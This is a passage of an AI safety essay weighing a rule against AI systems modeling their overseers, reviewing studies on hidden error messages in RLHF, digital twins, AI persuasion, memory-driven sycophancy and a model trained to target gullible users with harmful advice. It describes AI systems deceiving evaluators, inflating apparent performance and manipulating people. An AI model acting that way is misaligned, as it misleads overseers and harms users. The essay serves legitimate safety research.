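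Knowing overseers well matters much more when they are also the system's *principals*, the people whose goals it should serve. Shah contrasts Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. Much of Samantha's usefulness comes from detailed knowledge of one man. A real assistant like this would get most of its tasks and nearly all of its corrections from one person, so a rule against modeling that person would ruin the assistant.

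In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah predicted that a ban on human models would make systems less useful, and that people would therefore turn to other techniques. He thinks the audit argument weakens this prediction only slightly, since a system whose work passes an audit must already have some information about what the auditors want. His prediction is a serious problem for a total ban. The narrower rule would reduce a transit planner's usefulness fairly little, so the developers most tempted to ignore it would be those who build personal assistants.

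### Inferring goals from behavior

Some researchers make this kind of interpretation the system's central task. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and an AI working together, in which both receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. In the repeated version that *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyzes, the AI sees the person's actions and has to infer the preference behind them, which requires a model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how far the AI should revise its beliefs after an action depends on the person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation and with every possible goal. The note about the budget is weaker evidence of a concern about cost if this official was likely to write it for some other reason.

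The mathematics doesn't require the policy to belong to an individual. A developer could supply the policy of an average official, and the assistant would then respond as well as possible to that average rather than to any real official. The resulting loss in performance depends on how widely officials vary, and it is large in the example above.

The person's behavior may also depend on what they think the system already knows. An official who thinks the system has understood their objection to tunnels will stop mentioning them, and the system should not conclude that tunnels are now fine. To avoid that mistake, it needs some idea of what the official thinks it knows. An ordinary attempt to be helpful can therefore require a fairly intimate model of the overseer.

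Assistance games don't guarantee that the person stays well informed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human plays optimally. The assistant does this for the human's benefit, but a city that depends on seeing what its systems do could still miss something important, and a better model of the official would not necessarily prevent that.

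### A hidden error message

An overseer's ratings need interpreting as much as their notes do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare a system's outputs, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices. The developer then trains the system to score highly on the reward model. The usual theory assumes that an evaluator chooses outcome A over outcome B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B)))), where G is how good an outcome is to the evaluator and β is how consistently the evaluator chooses the better outcome. If β is 1 and G(A) exceeds G(B) by 2, the evaluator chooses A about 88% of the time. Given enough comparisons, the developer can estimate the differences in value from these percentages.

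This works only if the evaluator sees what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of it. Such an evaluator has to imagine what might have produced the visible part, and rates the average of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. If the developer ignores this, training rewards whatever looks good. The paper proves that the resulting system will inflate its apparent performance, spend effort on making a good impression at the expense of the work, or both, unless the behavior that looks best is also the best. In a blog post about the paper, Lang illustrates the wasted effort with a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in.

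Their example of inflation is an AI that installs graphics drivers and can send error messages where nobody will see them. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a working installation is worth 10 to the evaluator, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5, because someone will later rely on the broken software. If the installation fails and the AI hides the error, the evaluator sees a clean log, thinks there is an 80% chance that everything worked, and gives a rating of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5), or 7. A visible error would have received 0, so ordinary training teaches the AI to hide its errors.

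Now suppose the developer knows that the evaluator saw only the clean log and was 80% confident of success. The 7 is then a rating of a gamble, and is little evidence by itself of how the evaluator values a hidden failure. If the evaluator has also given a 10 to an installation that they watched succeed, the developer can write 7 = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2*h* and solve for *h*, the value of a hidden failure. The result is −5, which means the evaluator strongly dislikes hidden errors, even though the 7 seemed to reward one.

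Without the second rating, the equation has many solutions. For example, the 7 would also fit if success and hidden failure were each worth 7. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for what the feedback leaves undetermined. They show that there is no ambiguity in some situations, but that in others there is enough to allow arbitrarily bad results, even if the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. In small proof-of-concept experiments, they found that accounting for the evaluator's limited view can improve the trained system.

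*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) turns this correction into a general theory. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluator believes the AI did and treating the feedback as a judgment of that behavior, whatever the AI really did. For example, a robot hand hovering between a camera and a ball may appear to grasp the ball. If the evaluator approves, the approval should count in favor of grasping, because that is what the evaluator thought they saw.

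Lang and Forré's theoretical analysis at first requires an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. In the installation example, a fairly small error in that model changes the result a lot. If the evaluator was 80% confident but the developer thinks it was 70%, a hidden failure scores 0, no worse than an honest one. If the developer thinks it was 60%, a hidden failure scores 2.5, and training again favors hiding errors. Lang and Forré therefore require only a belief model broad enough to cover the true one, and suggest building it with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie most current AI systems.

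Whether the developer needs to know a particular evaluator's beliefs depends partly on how many evaluators there are. Suppose a trusting evaluator sees a clean log and is 95% confident that the installation worked, while a suspicious one is only 50% confident. They value the outcomes as before, so they give ratings of 9.25 and 2.5. A developer who assumes that each is 72.5% confident, the average, will infer from the trusting evaluator's rating that a hidden failure is worth about 7, and from the suspicious evaluator's that it is worth about −17. Both estimates are far from the correct value of −5, but the developer can recover that value by combining the average rating, 5.875, with the average confidence.

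General knowledge may be enough if many evaluators want the same thing and the developer pools their ratings. This supports the narrower rule for systems trained by large groups of people, but not for a system that answers to one official.

### Intentions without weaknesses

The behaviorist genie might be allowed an exception for its programmers and have a richer model of some of their intentions, but the model must still not be good enough for the genie to manipulate them psychologically. Arbital doesn't explain how to build such a model or how to tell when it has become too good. In the transit example, the system could know that the official wants low fares and no tunnels, but not that the official skips the ridership forecast.

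A system can't reliably infer what an official wants without also modeling the official's weaknesses. Suppose an official has approved six plans whose ridership forecasts were obviously wrong. The official may not care about ridership, or may care a great deal but never read the forecasts. A system that can represent what the official wants but not what the official overlooks can only consider the first explanation, so it will conclude that ridership doesn't matter and stop forecasting it carefully. The city then gets the same bad forecasts that a manipulative system would have given it on purpose.

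Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a system cannot learn both a person's values and how that person makes choices without further assumptions. The same choice might reflect good judgment in pursuit of one goal or poor judgment in pursuit of another. In a 2019 paper, Shah and three co-authors examined whether a system could learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Shah discussed the paper on the podcast AXRP (2020). A system that learned the official's biases would understand the official's wishes much better, and it would also know which mistakes the official tends to make.

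If an honest system knows that the official skips the forecast, it can discount the official's approval of the forecast and ask somebody else to check it. A dishonest system can use the same knowledge to hide a flaw in the forecast.

The official could instead state their intentions before seeing any plans. They might write that a minute of waiting is as bad as two minutes of riding, and that ridership matters more than construction cost. This reveals very little about how the official checks a plan. Kumar and Garrabrant warn in *Thoughts on Human Models* that explicit specifications are fragile because they usually leave out things people care about, so the system would have to keep asking questions. That seems tolerable, and asking about ridership would resolve an ambiguity left by the six approvals.

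A system with a good model of its overseer's intentions and a record of the overseer's decisions has most of what it needs to model the overseer's errors. If it knows that an official cares about ridership, and has seen the official approve six terrible forecasts, it can easily infer that the official isn't reading them. To let the system learn the overseer's intentions but not their weaknesses, the developer would have to stop it from seeing the overseer's verdicts on its own work.

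Even a model of only an overseer's intentions can be harmful. A salesperson who knows what a customer wants has an advantage over one who knows only that the customer is bad at arithmetic. If the system knows that the official hates tunnels, it can disguise the next one by calling it a "covered cutting".

### Moving the correction into training

A defender of the narrower rule can agree that someone has to model the overseer but deny that the system has to do it. In the procedure Lang and Forré describe, the developer uses the model of the evaluator's beliefs to infer what the evaluator values, then trains the AI on the result. In the installation example, the AI receives −5 for hiding an error, and it needs no information about the evaluator's 80% confidence or even the evaluator's existence.

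An AI can learn an evaluator's blind spots from uncorrected ratings. If it gets a 7 for hiding an error, it learns where the evaluator doesn't look. Correcting the ratings removes both this information and the incentive to use it. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, correction moves the human modeling out of the system and into the outer loop of development, where they expected the pressure to fool people to be weaker.

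The developer may not need a profile of the evaluator. In the discussion of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang suggested showing the reward model only what the evaluator saw while it learns from the ratings, then having it judge the full record, including anything the evaluator missed. Ideally, it would learn what a good installation is from cases where the visible log was enough, then recognize hidden failures when given the whole log. This requires a record of what was on the evaluator's screen. It also requires the reward model to generalize as intended, which is not guaranteed.

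Correcting the ratings doesn't help the planner interpret instructions that arrive after training, such as a note from the official saying "take another look at the budget." The city could add a second program with a detailed model of the official to translate the note into a specific instruction, such as "cut the cost by 5%" or "move the number 4 bus." The planner could then design transit without its own model of the official, and the translator would do no design work. People could check the translator's short messages much more easily than a whole transit plan. Still, a bad translation could mislead the planner for weeks, and the planner could learn something about the official from a long enough series of translations.

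Dividing the work also loses some of the appeal of assistance games, in which the person teaches and the assistant learns because both benefit. A planner that receives a finished reward has no particular reason to ask the official what the reward was meant to capture. If the developer wrongly estimated the evaluator's confidence at 60%, the AI will hide errors as readily as if nobody had corrected the ratings, and it will have no model of the evaluator with which to detect the mistake.

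The separation is also less complete if the developer follows Lang and Forré's suggestion and builds the belief model from a foundation model, because the system itself may well start from the same one. The system would then lack the evaluator's particular history but have the same ability to infer the evaluator's beliefs from such a history, and a few dozen of the official's notes might be enough for that.

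## What individual data add to prediction and persuasion

Withholding an overseer model from an AI system is worthwhile only if the model would give the system something that general knowledge of people doesn't. Researchers have measured that difference for survey respondents, smokers, donors, and volunteers who argued with a chatbot. None of these people supervised an AI system, so the results apply to overseers only by analogy. They are still useful because the best experiments keep the language model and the task the same and vary only the information the model has about the person.

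### Copying a survey respondent

A *digital twin* is a language model given one person's data and told to answer new questions as that person would. Many researchers build their twins from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset collected from 2,058 Americans. Each person answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, and took part in well-known experiments on human error. To make a twin, a researcher puts most of one person's answers into the model's prompt and asks the model to predict the rest.

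A twin's accuracy is usually scored as 1 minus its error as a fraction of the largest possible error. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is 1 out of a possible 6, and the accuracy is 0.833. When Toubia and colleagues repeated 88 of the questions after about two weeks, people's new answers matched their old ones with an accuracy of 0.817. The twins' accuracy was about 0.72, or 88% of that.

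A model can score well without any information about particular people. Suppose 100 transport officials rate a plan from 1 to 7, and 25 of them give it a 3, 50 give it a 4, and 25 give it a 5. A program that guesses 4 for everybody can't distinguish strict officials from lenient ones, but it is wrong by only half a point on average on a scale that spans six points, so its accuracy is 0.917.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore compared full twins with versions given less information. They invited Toubia's respondents back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share an article or apply for a job. They also measured how well each version ranked people on a question, using the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

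| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

General knowledge of people accounts for 88% of the full twins' improvement in accuracy over random answers. Age, sex, income, politics and ten other facts about the person account for most of the rest. The hundreds of remaining answers added 0.002 to accuracy, which could easily be due to chance.

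The full twins did improve the correlation, though it stayed weak. Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how correlation can improve when the errors don't shrink. Two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics might guess 3 for both, while their full twins might guess 3 and 5. Every guess is off by one point, but the full twins' guesses put the two people in the right order.

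For a system with overseers, ranking them correctly could matter more than predicting each one accurately. A system that could choose which of two officials received a plan would only need to identify the more lenient one. Accuracy figures alone may therefore understate how useful individual data are.

The twins were also too similar to one another, with answers that varied less than the people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from its human's answer but only 0.175 away from the answer of a model given no information about that person. Peng and colleagues tried other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall than the original GPT-4.1.

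Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, got similar results from several newer models. Accuracy on Toubia's 17 held-out tasks was 68% to 72%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the correlations were within the range that random answers would produce.

The twins also did poorly at reproducing human mistakes. In one task, the best strategy is to bet on the likelier outcome every time. Only 30% of people did so, but every model did. In a scenario where accepting a vaccine was the safer choice, about 45% of people refused it, compared with less than 10% of the twins from each of the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a figure. A twin that reasons better than the person it simulates is a bad guide to what that person will overlook. A model may still be able to describe a bias that it doesn't reproduce when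 simulating a person, so these results don't show that the models lack information about human error.

### Which data help

Peng's new studies covered topics that the original survey hadn't, which is a hard test. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) ran an easier test in *Synthetic Personalities*. They gave three models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in a long-running German household survey, then asked them to predict each person's answers to 183 other questions from the same survey. Using all the available answers instead of demographics alone raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and the correlation by about 0.22. The best correlation was 0.59, three times what Peng found.

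Individual data can add a lot, but most of the German questions were about people's circumstances, such as their housing, work, income and experience of migration. Only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. A person's other answers may nearly determine whether they rent their home, but probably no information comes as close to determining whether they will notice a bad ridership forecast.

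Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe work by Park and colleagues, who gave their twins transcripts of two-hour interviews. On a general survey of American attitudes, these twins predicted people's answers 83% as well as the people repeated their own. Twins given only demographics reached 74%. This gain is larger than Peng's, on questions closer to opinion, so Peng's result shouldn't be treated as an upper limit.

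A person's past judgments seem to be the most promising data for predicting how they will judge similar things. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. The models were given seven of a person's ratings and some facts about the person, and predicted the other three. They chose the exact rating from five options 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smoker was rating. Models given the facts but not the past ratings were right no more than 39% of the time.

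This is the closest any of these studies comes to an overseer model, and seven verdicts were enough to help. A system that submitted forty drafts to an anonymous official would have far more verdicts to learn from. But Han and colleagues' comparison didn't include a program that repeats each person's most common rating. If a smoker has called five of seven messages "very good," guessing "very good" again requires no insight into which messages that smoker likes. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing how generously each person rates, which helps a system much less than knowing which page an official skips.

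People's writing about other subjects seems to help less. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They also ran the models without the posts. The posts improved predictions for some traits and models but not for others. Gemma, a small open model, predicted people's openness to new experience slightly better without the posts.

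GPT-4's average error on the same trait was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for guesses drawn at random from the general population's scores. Its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Half of all the users scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that tended to guess high would have a low average error. Knowledge of an individual should improve predictions most when that person is unusual, but these models were least accurate for unusual people. All four models are now old, so a current one might infer more from the posts.

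What a profile describes also matters. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model use survey answers from 100 people to write separate accounts of each person's background, values and way of making decisions. The account of decision-making included predictions of which reasoning errors the person was prone to. Adding the account of values to the other two raised accuracy by 1.44 percentage points with one small model and 1.22 with another. Adding the account of decision-making to the other two made no significant difference with either model.

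This is roughly the distinction between an overseer's intentions and weaknesses. If the result carried over to overseers, a system that knew what an official wanted would gain little from a description of the official's errors. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. Nearly all the gain from values came from questions about whether the person would buy a product at a given price, where it obviously helps to know how someone feels about spending money. And the predicted errors came from a general questionnaire, not from watching these people check anything.

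### Persuading strangers

A system could predict someone badly and still influence them, so persuasion needs its own evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, most of them with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

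Some of the models also had information about the person they were trying to persuade. In one version, the prompt included the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers used those details and nine facts about the person's demographics and politics to train the model, or to train a second model that chose among its possible replies. Across all these methods, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point.

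Other changes increased persuasion more than personal data did, some of them by much more. A prompt that told the model to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a reward model on more than 56,000 other conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. When it picked the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, open-source models became 2.32 points more persuasive. The leading companies' models gained only 0.63 points, still slightly more than the gain from personal data.

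If 1,000 reviewers had opinions of a plan spread evenly from 0 to 100, and approved it when their opinion was above 50, raising every opinion by 0.43 points would win about four more approvals, and raising every opinion by 2.3 points would win about 23.

The reward model's knowledge was general, in that it came from conversations with other people. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model was rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. The listener had a generic profile, either neutral or stubborn. With a stubborn listener, a small model learned that lying worked without knowing about any individual. In a set of test cases named after London's Old Bailey court, it went from about one invented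 claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

But in Hackenburg's comparison, even the model without personal data talked to each person for seven turns on average and could respond to objections as they came up. The 0.43 points are what a profile added to that, so they exclude the effect of anything the model learned during the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from what the model learned about the person, and the rest may come from having room for more arguments.

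The profiles also contained little information, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. An overseer might read a system's reports every week for years, and the system would learn from each verdict how its last attempt went. An experiment with strangers can't measure what a system could learn that way.

Tailoring can also go wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short appeals from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone quite different. People and a language model each wrote appeals of all three kinds.

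In the first study, which had 658 participants, correctly tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, and falsely tailored appeals raised the least. In the second, which had 642, correctly tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1%, and falsely tailored ones 11.0%. False tailoring therefore had almost no effect on donations in the second study, but readers still found the language model's falsely tailored appeals less persuasive. They rated them 4.55 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for its generic appeals and 4.93 for its correctly tailored ones.

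Caffier and colleagues sorted readers into only 24 groups, so their study tested knowledge about types of people, not individuals. Still, it suggests that a system with a mistaken profile of its overseer could do worse than one that treats the overseer like anyone else. That would give a system some reason to rely on general psychology until it had enough evidence about the individual.

### One person's pulse

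Physiology was at the most general end of the list of things a transit designer might know, because everyone's body works in much the same way. But a live heart-rate reading describes one person at one moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a persuader could do with such readings.

Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received a summary of the readings after every reply, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants wore the same headset in all four conversations and didn't know during the first two that the model could receive the readings.

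In those first two conversations, people rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, the readings were associated with an additional shift of 0.57 points toward the model's position on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with readings and 12 of 46 without.

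The shift of 0.57 that Wei and colleagues found isn't really comparable to the 0.43 points out of 100 that personal data added in Hackenburg's experiment. It is far larger, at about a tenth of the scale, but their study had few participants, and its confidence interval runs from almost nothing to nearly a fifth of the scale.

The readings also came with extra instructions, so it isn't clear whether the readings or the instructions made the difference. In a preliminary test, judges hardly ever saw the model adapt to emotion when it had only the readings, and saw it 15% of the time when it had only the instructions. With both, they saw it almost every time. But a model can visibly adapt to a reading it has misunderstood. With the readings, the model also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, and that style might have been more persuasive regardless of the person's pulse. Giving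 the model another person's readings in some conversations would have shown whether it was using the person's own data.

If the effect is real, the narrower rule would have to bar measurements of the overseer, even if it permitted physiology as general knowledge. A system with no name, history or profile for the overseer could still learn from a webcam or a watch which sentence had made the overseer uneasy. Telling the overseer about the sensor might not be enough. After Wei and colleagues told participants that the model could use their readings, one participant said it was still impossible to tell what the model was doing with the readings.

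### Errors that strangers share

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how models can get mistakes past people who are looking for them, which is different from changing people's opinions. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

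Training made the evaluators approve more of the work, but the work hardly got better. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model learned to invent evidence from the story, and its programs had fewer of the common errors people check for.

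On the story questions, the model misled people whose judgments had played no part in its training. One reward model learned from evaluators in an earlier study, and the other from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 other people through a freelancing site to judge the model's answers. The model had no information about these judges, so it must have fooled them by exploiting weaknesses they shared with other people.

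Serious flaws in the training weaken this as evidence for shared blind spots. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received no story text. Neither the model nor the reward models had enough information to identify the right answers, so the model could learn little more than how to sound convincing.

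Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward go up while the answers got worse. They didn't rerun the other two setups or repeat the human evaluation, and apparently nobody else has. They still think that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how often ordinary training has this effect.

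Part of the original result still helps show whose weaknesses a model exploits. Even if the training was unrealistic, it used one group's judgments and produced wrong answers that a different group accepted more often. Only the size of the effect is in doubt, because a model that could have found the right answers would have relied less on making wrong ones convincing.

The programming experiment is less clear-cut. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human judgments to train on, so they first watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward was a crude profile of the group of evaluators, though not of any one of them. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts of different evaluators.

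A two-test rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a colleague's verdict did. A system with only general knowledge of how such people check programs would therefore gain little from using one evaluator's verdicts to predict another's. But 0.63 is well short of perfect agreement, and the remaining disagreement could come from personal blind spots, which an overseer model could exploit, or from carelessness, which nobody could predict. Having the same evaluators judge the same programs twice would help separate these causes, but Wen and colleagues showed each evaluator a problem only once because a second look might have made them better at judging it.

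## What systems do with facts about the person they are dealing with

A small average effect can come from a large effect on a few people. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data made language models 0.43 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. The average would have been the same if the data had made no difference for 98% of the participants and had made the models 21.5 points more persuasive to the other 2%. If all of a city's plans go through one official, the city mostly needs to know whether that official is among the people whom personal data makes much easier to persuade.

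Some experiments examine what a system does with facts about the person it is dealing with. Most of these people were users with no power over the system, but in the most alarming experiment the person was about to replace it.

### Agreement and mirroring

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophancy changes when a model has information about a real user, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each scenario ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic only if it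 gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

The models answered with no context, with one student's conversations, or with a memory profile (notes about the student extracted from those conversations). The changes below are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
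|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Most of the evidence is against the idea that a model flatters people more when it has more information about them. A memory profile contains nothing about the student that the conversations didn't, yet it raised Gemini's rate of agreement by almost four times as much as the conversations did. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this mattered more than the facts. They also had the students rate how well two of the models had inferred their personalities, and students who gave a model higher ratings didn't get significantly more agreement from it. Unrelated conversations containing nothing about the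 student also raised agreement, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

A model doesn't need to know anything about a particular student to tell them they were right, since most people like to hear it. A rule that let the model keep its general knowledge of psychology would probably leave most of this flattery in place.

By contrast, mirroring someone's opinions seems to depend on how accurately the model has inferred them. The students also read pairs of short explanations of policies on ten political topics, one written with their conversations as context and one without. Including the conversations did not, on its own, significantly change how closely an explanation matched a student's views. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched them more closely than when it had inferred nothing, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.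 Jain and colleagues couldn't randomly assign whose politics the models inferred accurately, and students who reveal their politics to a chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, it makes sense that a model would have to infer someone's politics before it could mirror them.

These students were users, not overseers, but the difference between flattery and mirroring probably applies to overseers too. A transit system could praise any official's judgment, but it would have to know that this official dislikes tunnels to describe one as a regrettable last resort. The narrower rule would prevent the tailored description but not the praise.

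### Remembering the opinion and forgetting the objection

Several companies sell memory systems, which store short notes about a user and add them to later prompts. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST to test whether such notes make a model defer to a user's mistakes. It works like this:

1. The researchers take a question with an accepted answer, about science, medicine or everyday morality.
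2. One language model plays a user whose misconception leads to a particular wrong answer, and another plays an assistant. They talk for up to four turns each.
3. A memory system extracts notes from the conversation.
4. The model under test answers the original question with those notes in its prompt.

The score is the share of questions on which the model switches to the user's wrong answer, counting only questions it gets right with no context. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time when given notes from the three memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with notes from Mem0, the system that produced the most sycophancy overall. The effect was much smaller in science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 never switched more than 3.7% of the time.

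Mem0's notes on the moral questions averaged only 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words. The models deferred to the user less when given the full conversation, even though it contained far more information about the user. Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extraction step, which tends to record what the user believes and drop the assistant's objections. Replacing the notes with a summary of what both the user and the assistant had said cut GPT-5.2's rate of deference with Mem0 from 41.0% to 12.8%.

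Sycophancy also depends on how the prompt presents the information. When the researchers put the whole conversation into a memory system's prompt, as if it were a stored memory, sycophancy on the moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt. This fits Jain's suspicion that models respond partly to information being labeled as personal.

The MIST users were simulated and had no authority over the models, but the result complicates efforts to limit what a system remembers about an overseer. Suppose the transit system's notes say that the official considers ridership forecasts a waste of time, and also contain the system's own explanation of why the city needs them. If the developer keeps the profile small by deleting everything except the official's opinion, the system may start leaving the forecasts out, which is worse than what it would do with the full record or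 no record.

Notes about a person can also help. On moral questions where the simulated user was right and the model was initially wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to the right answer 87% of the time. Whether deferring to an official does harm depends a lot on how often the official is right.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer experiment with real people, found less cause for concern. For five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a control group's had no personal information. Personalization made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how useful they found it, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a final task.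 People in every group felt closer to the chatbot over the five days.

After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet and differed from the control only in its instructions, so the instructions may explain that group's result.

In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often people disclosed something about themselves. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the group whose chatbot remembered them. People in the memory group didn't report opening up more than the control group did. A system that remembers what an official overseeing it says might therefore gradually learn more about that official without the official noticing. Like the persuasion results, these are averages, and they could hide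 a few people whom the chatbot influenced strongly.

### Singling out the people who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately looked for harm to a few users. The users were simulated, but their ratings trained the model, so they were also overseers by the definition used here.

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small and now old. In the main experiment it played a therapist to users with problems such as gambling, drinking or theft, and each prompt included background notes on the user. A second copy of the model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process.

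They made some of the users "gameable," meaning that harmful behavior could win their approval. The notes on these users suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and the users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their bad habits. The notes on the other users suggested they were independent and made their own decisions. When 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage bad habits in those users and give everyone else sensible advice. In one example, a trained model told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine taken from the pharmacy would be like a temporary loan.

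An example with invented numbers shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose independent users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, while gameable users rate good advice 4 and encouragement 9. If 2% of users are gameable and the model can't tell who they are, good advice averages 7.92 and encouragement 2.14, so training favors good advice for everyone. Encouragement would score higher only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it prefers and average 8.02. That is only 0.1 more than giving everyone good advice, but the average rises however few users are gameable.

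I think this is the best argument for the narrower rule in any of these experiments. Overseers with good judgment protect those with bad judgment only as long as the model has no usable cue for telling them apart.

A system can learn to target people using almost any fact about them. Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with two equally large groups of users, whose notes differed only in the user's favorite color. The model learned to encourage bad habits in users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Liking red doesn't suggest that someone is gullible, so the model must have learned the connection from the ratings. A developer could therefore remove every psychological description from a system's data and still leave it enough information to target people.

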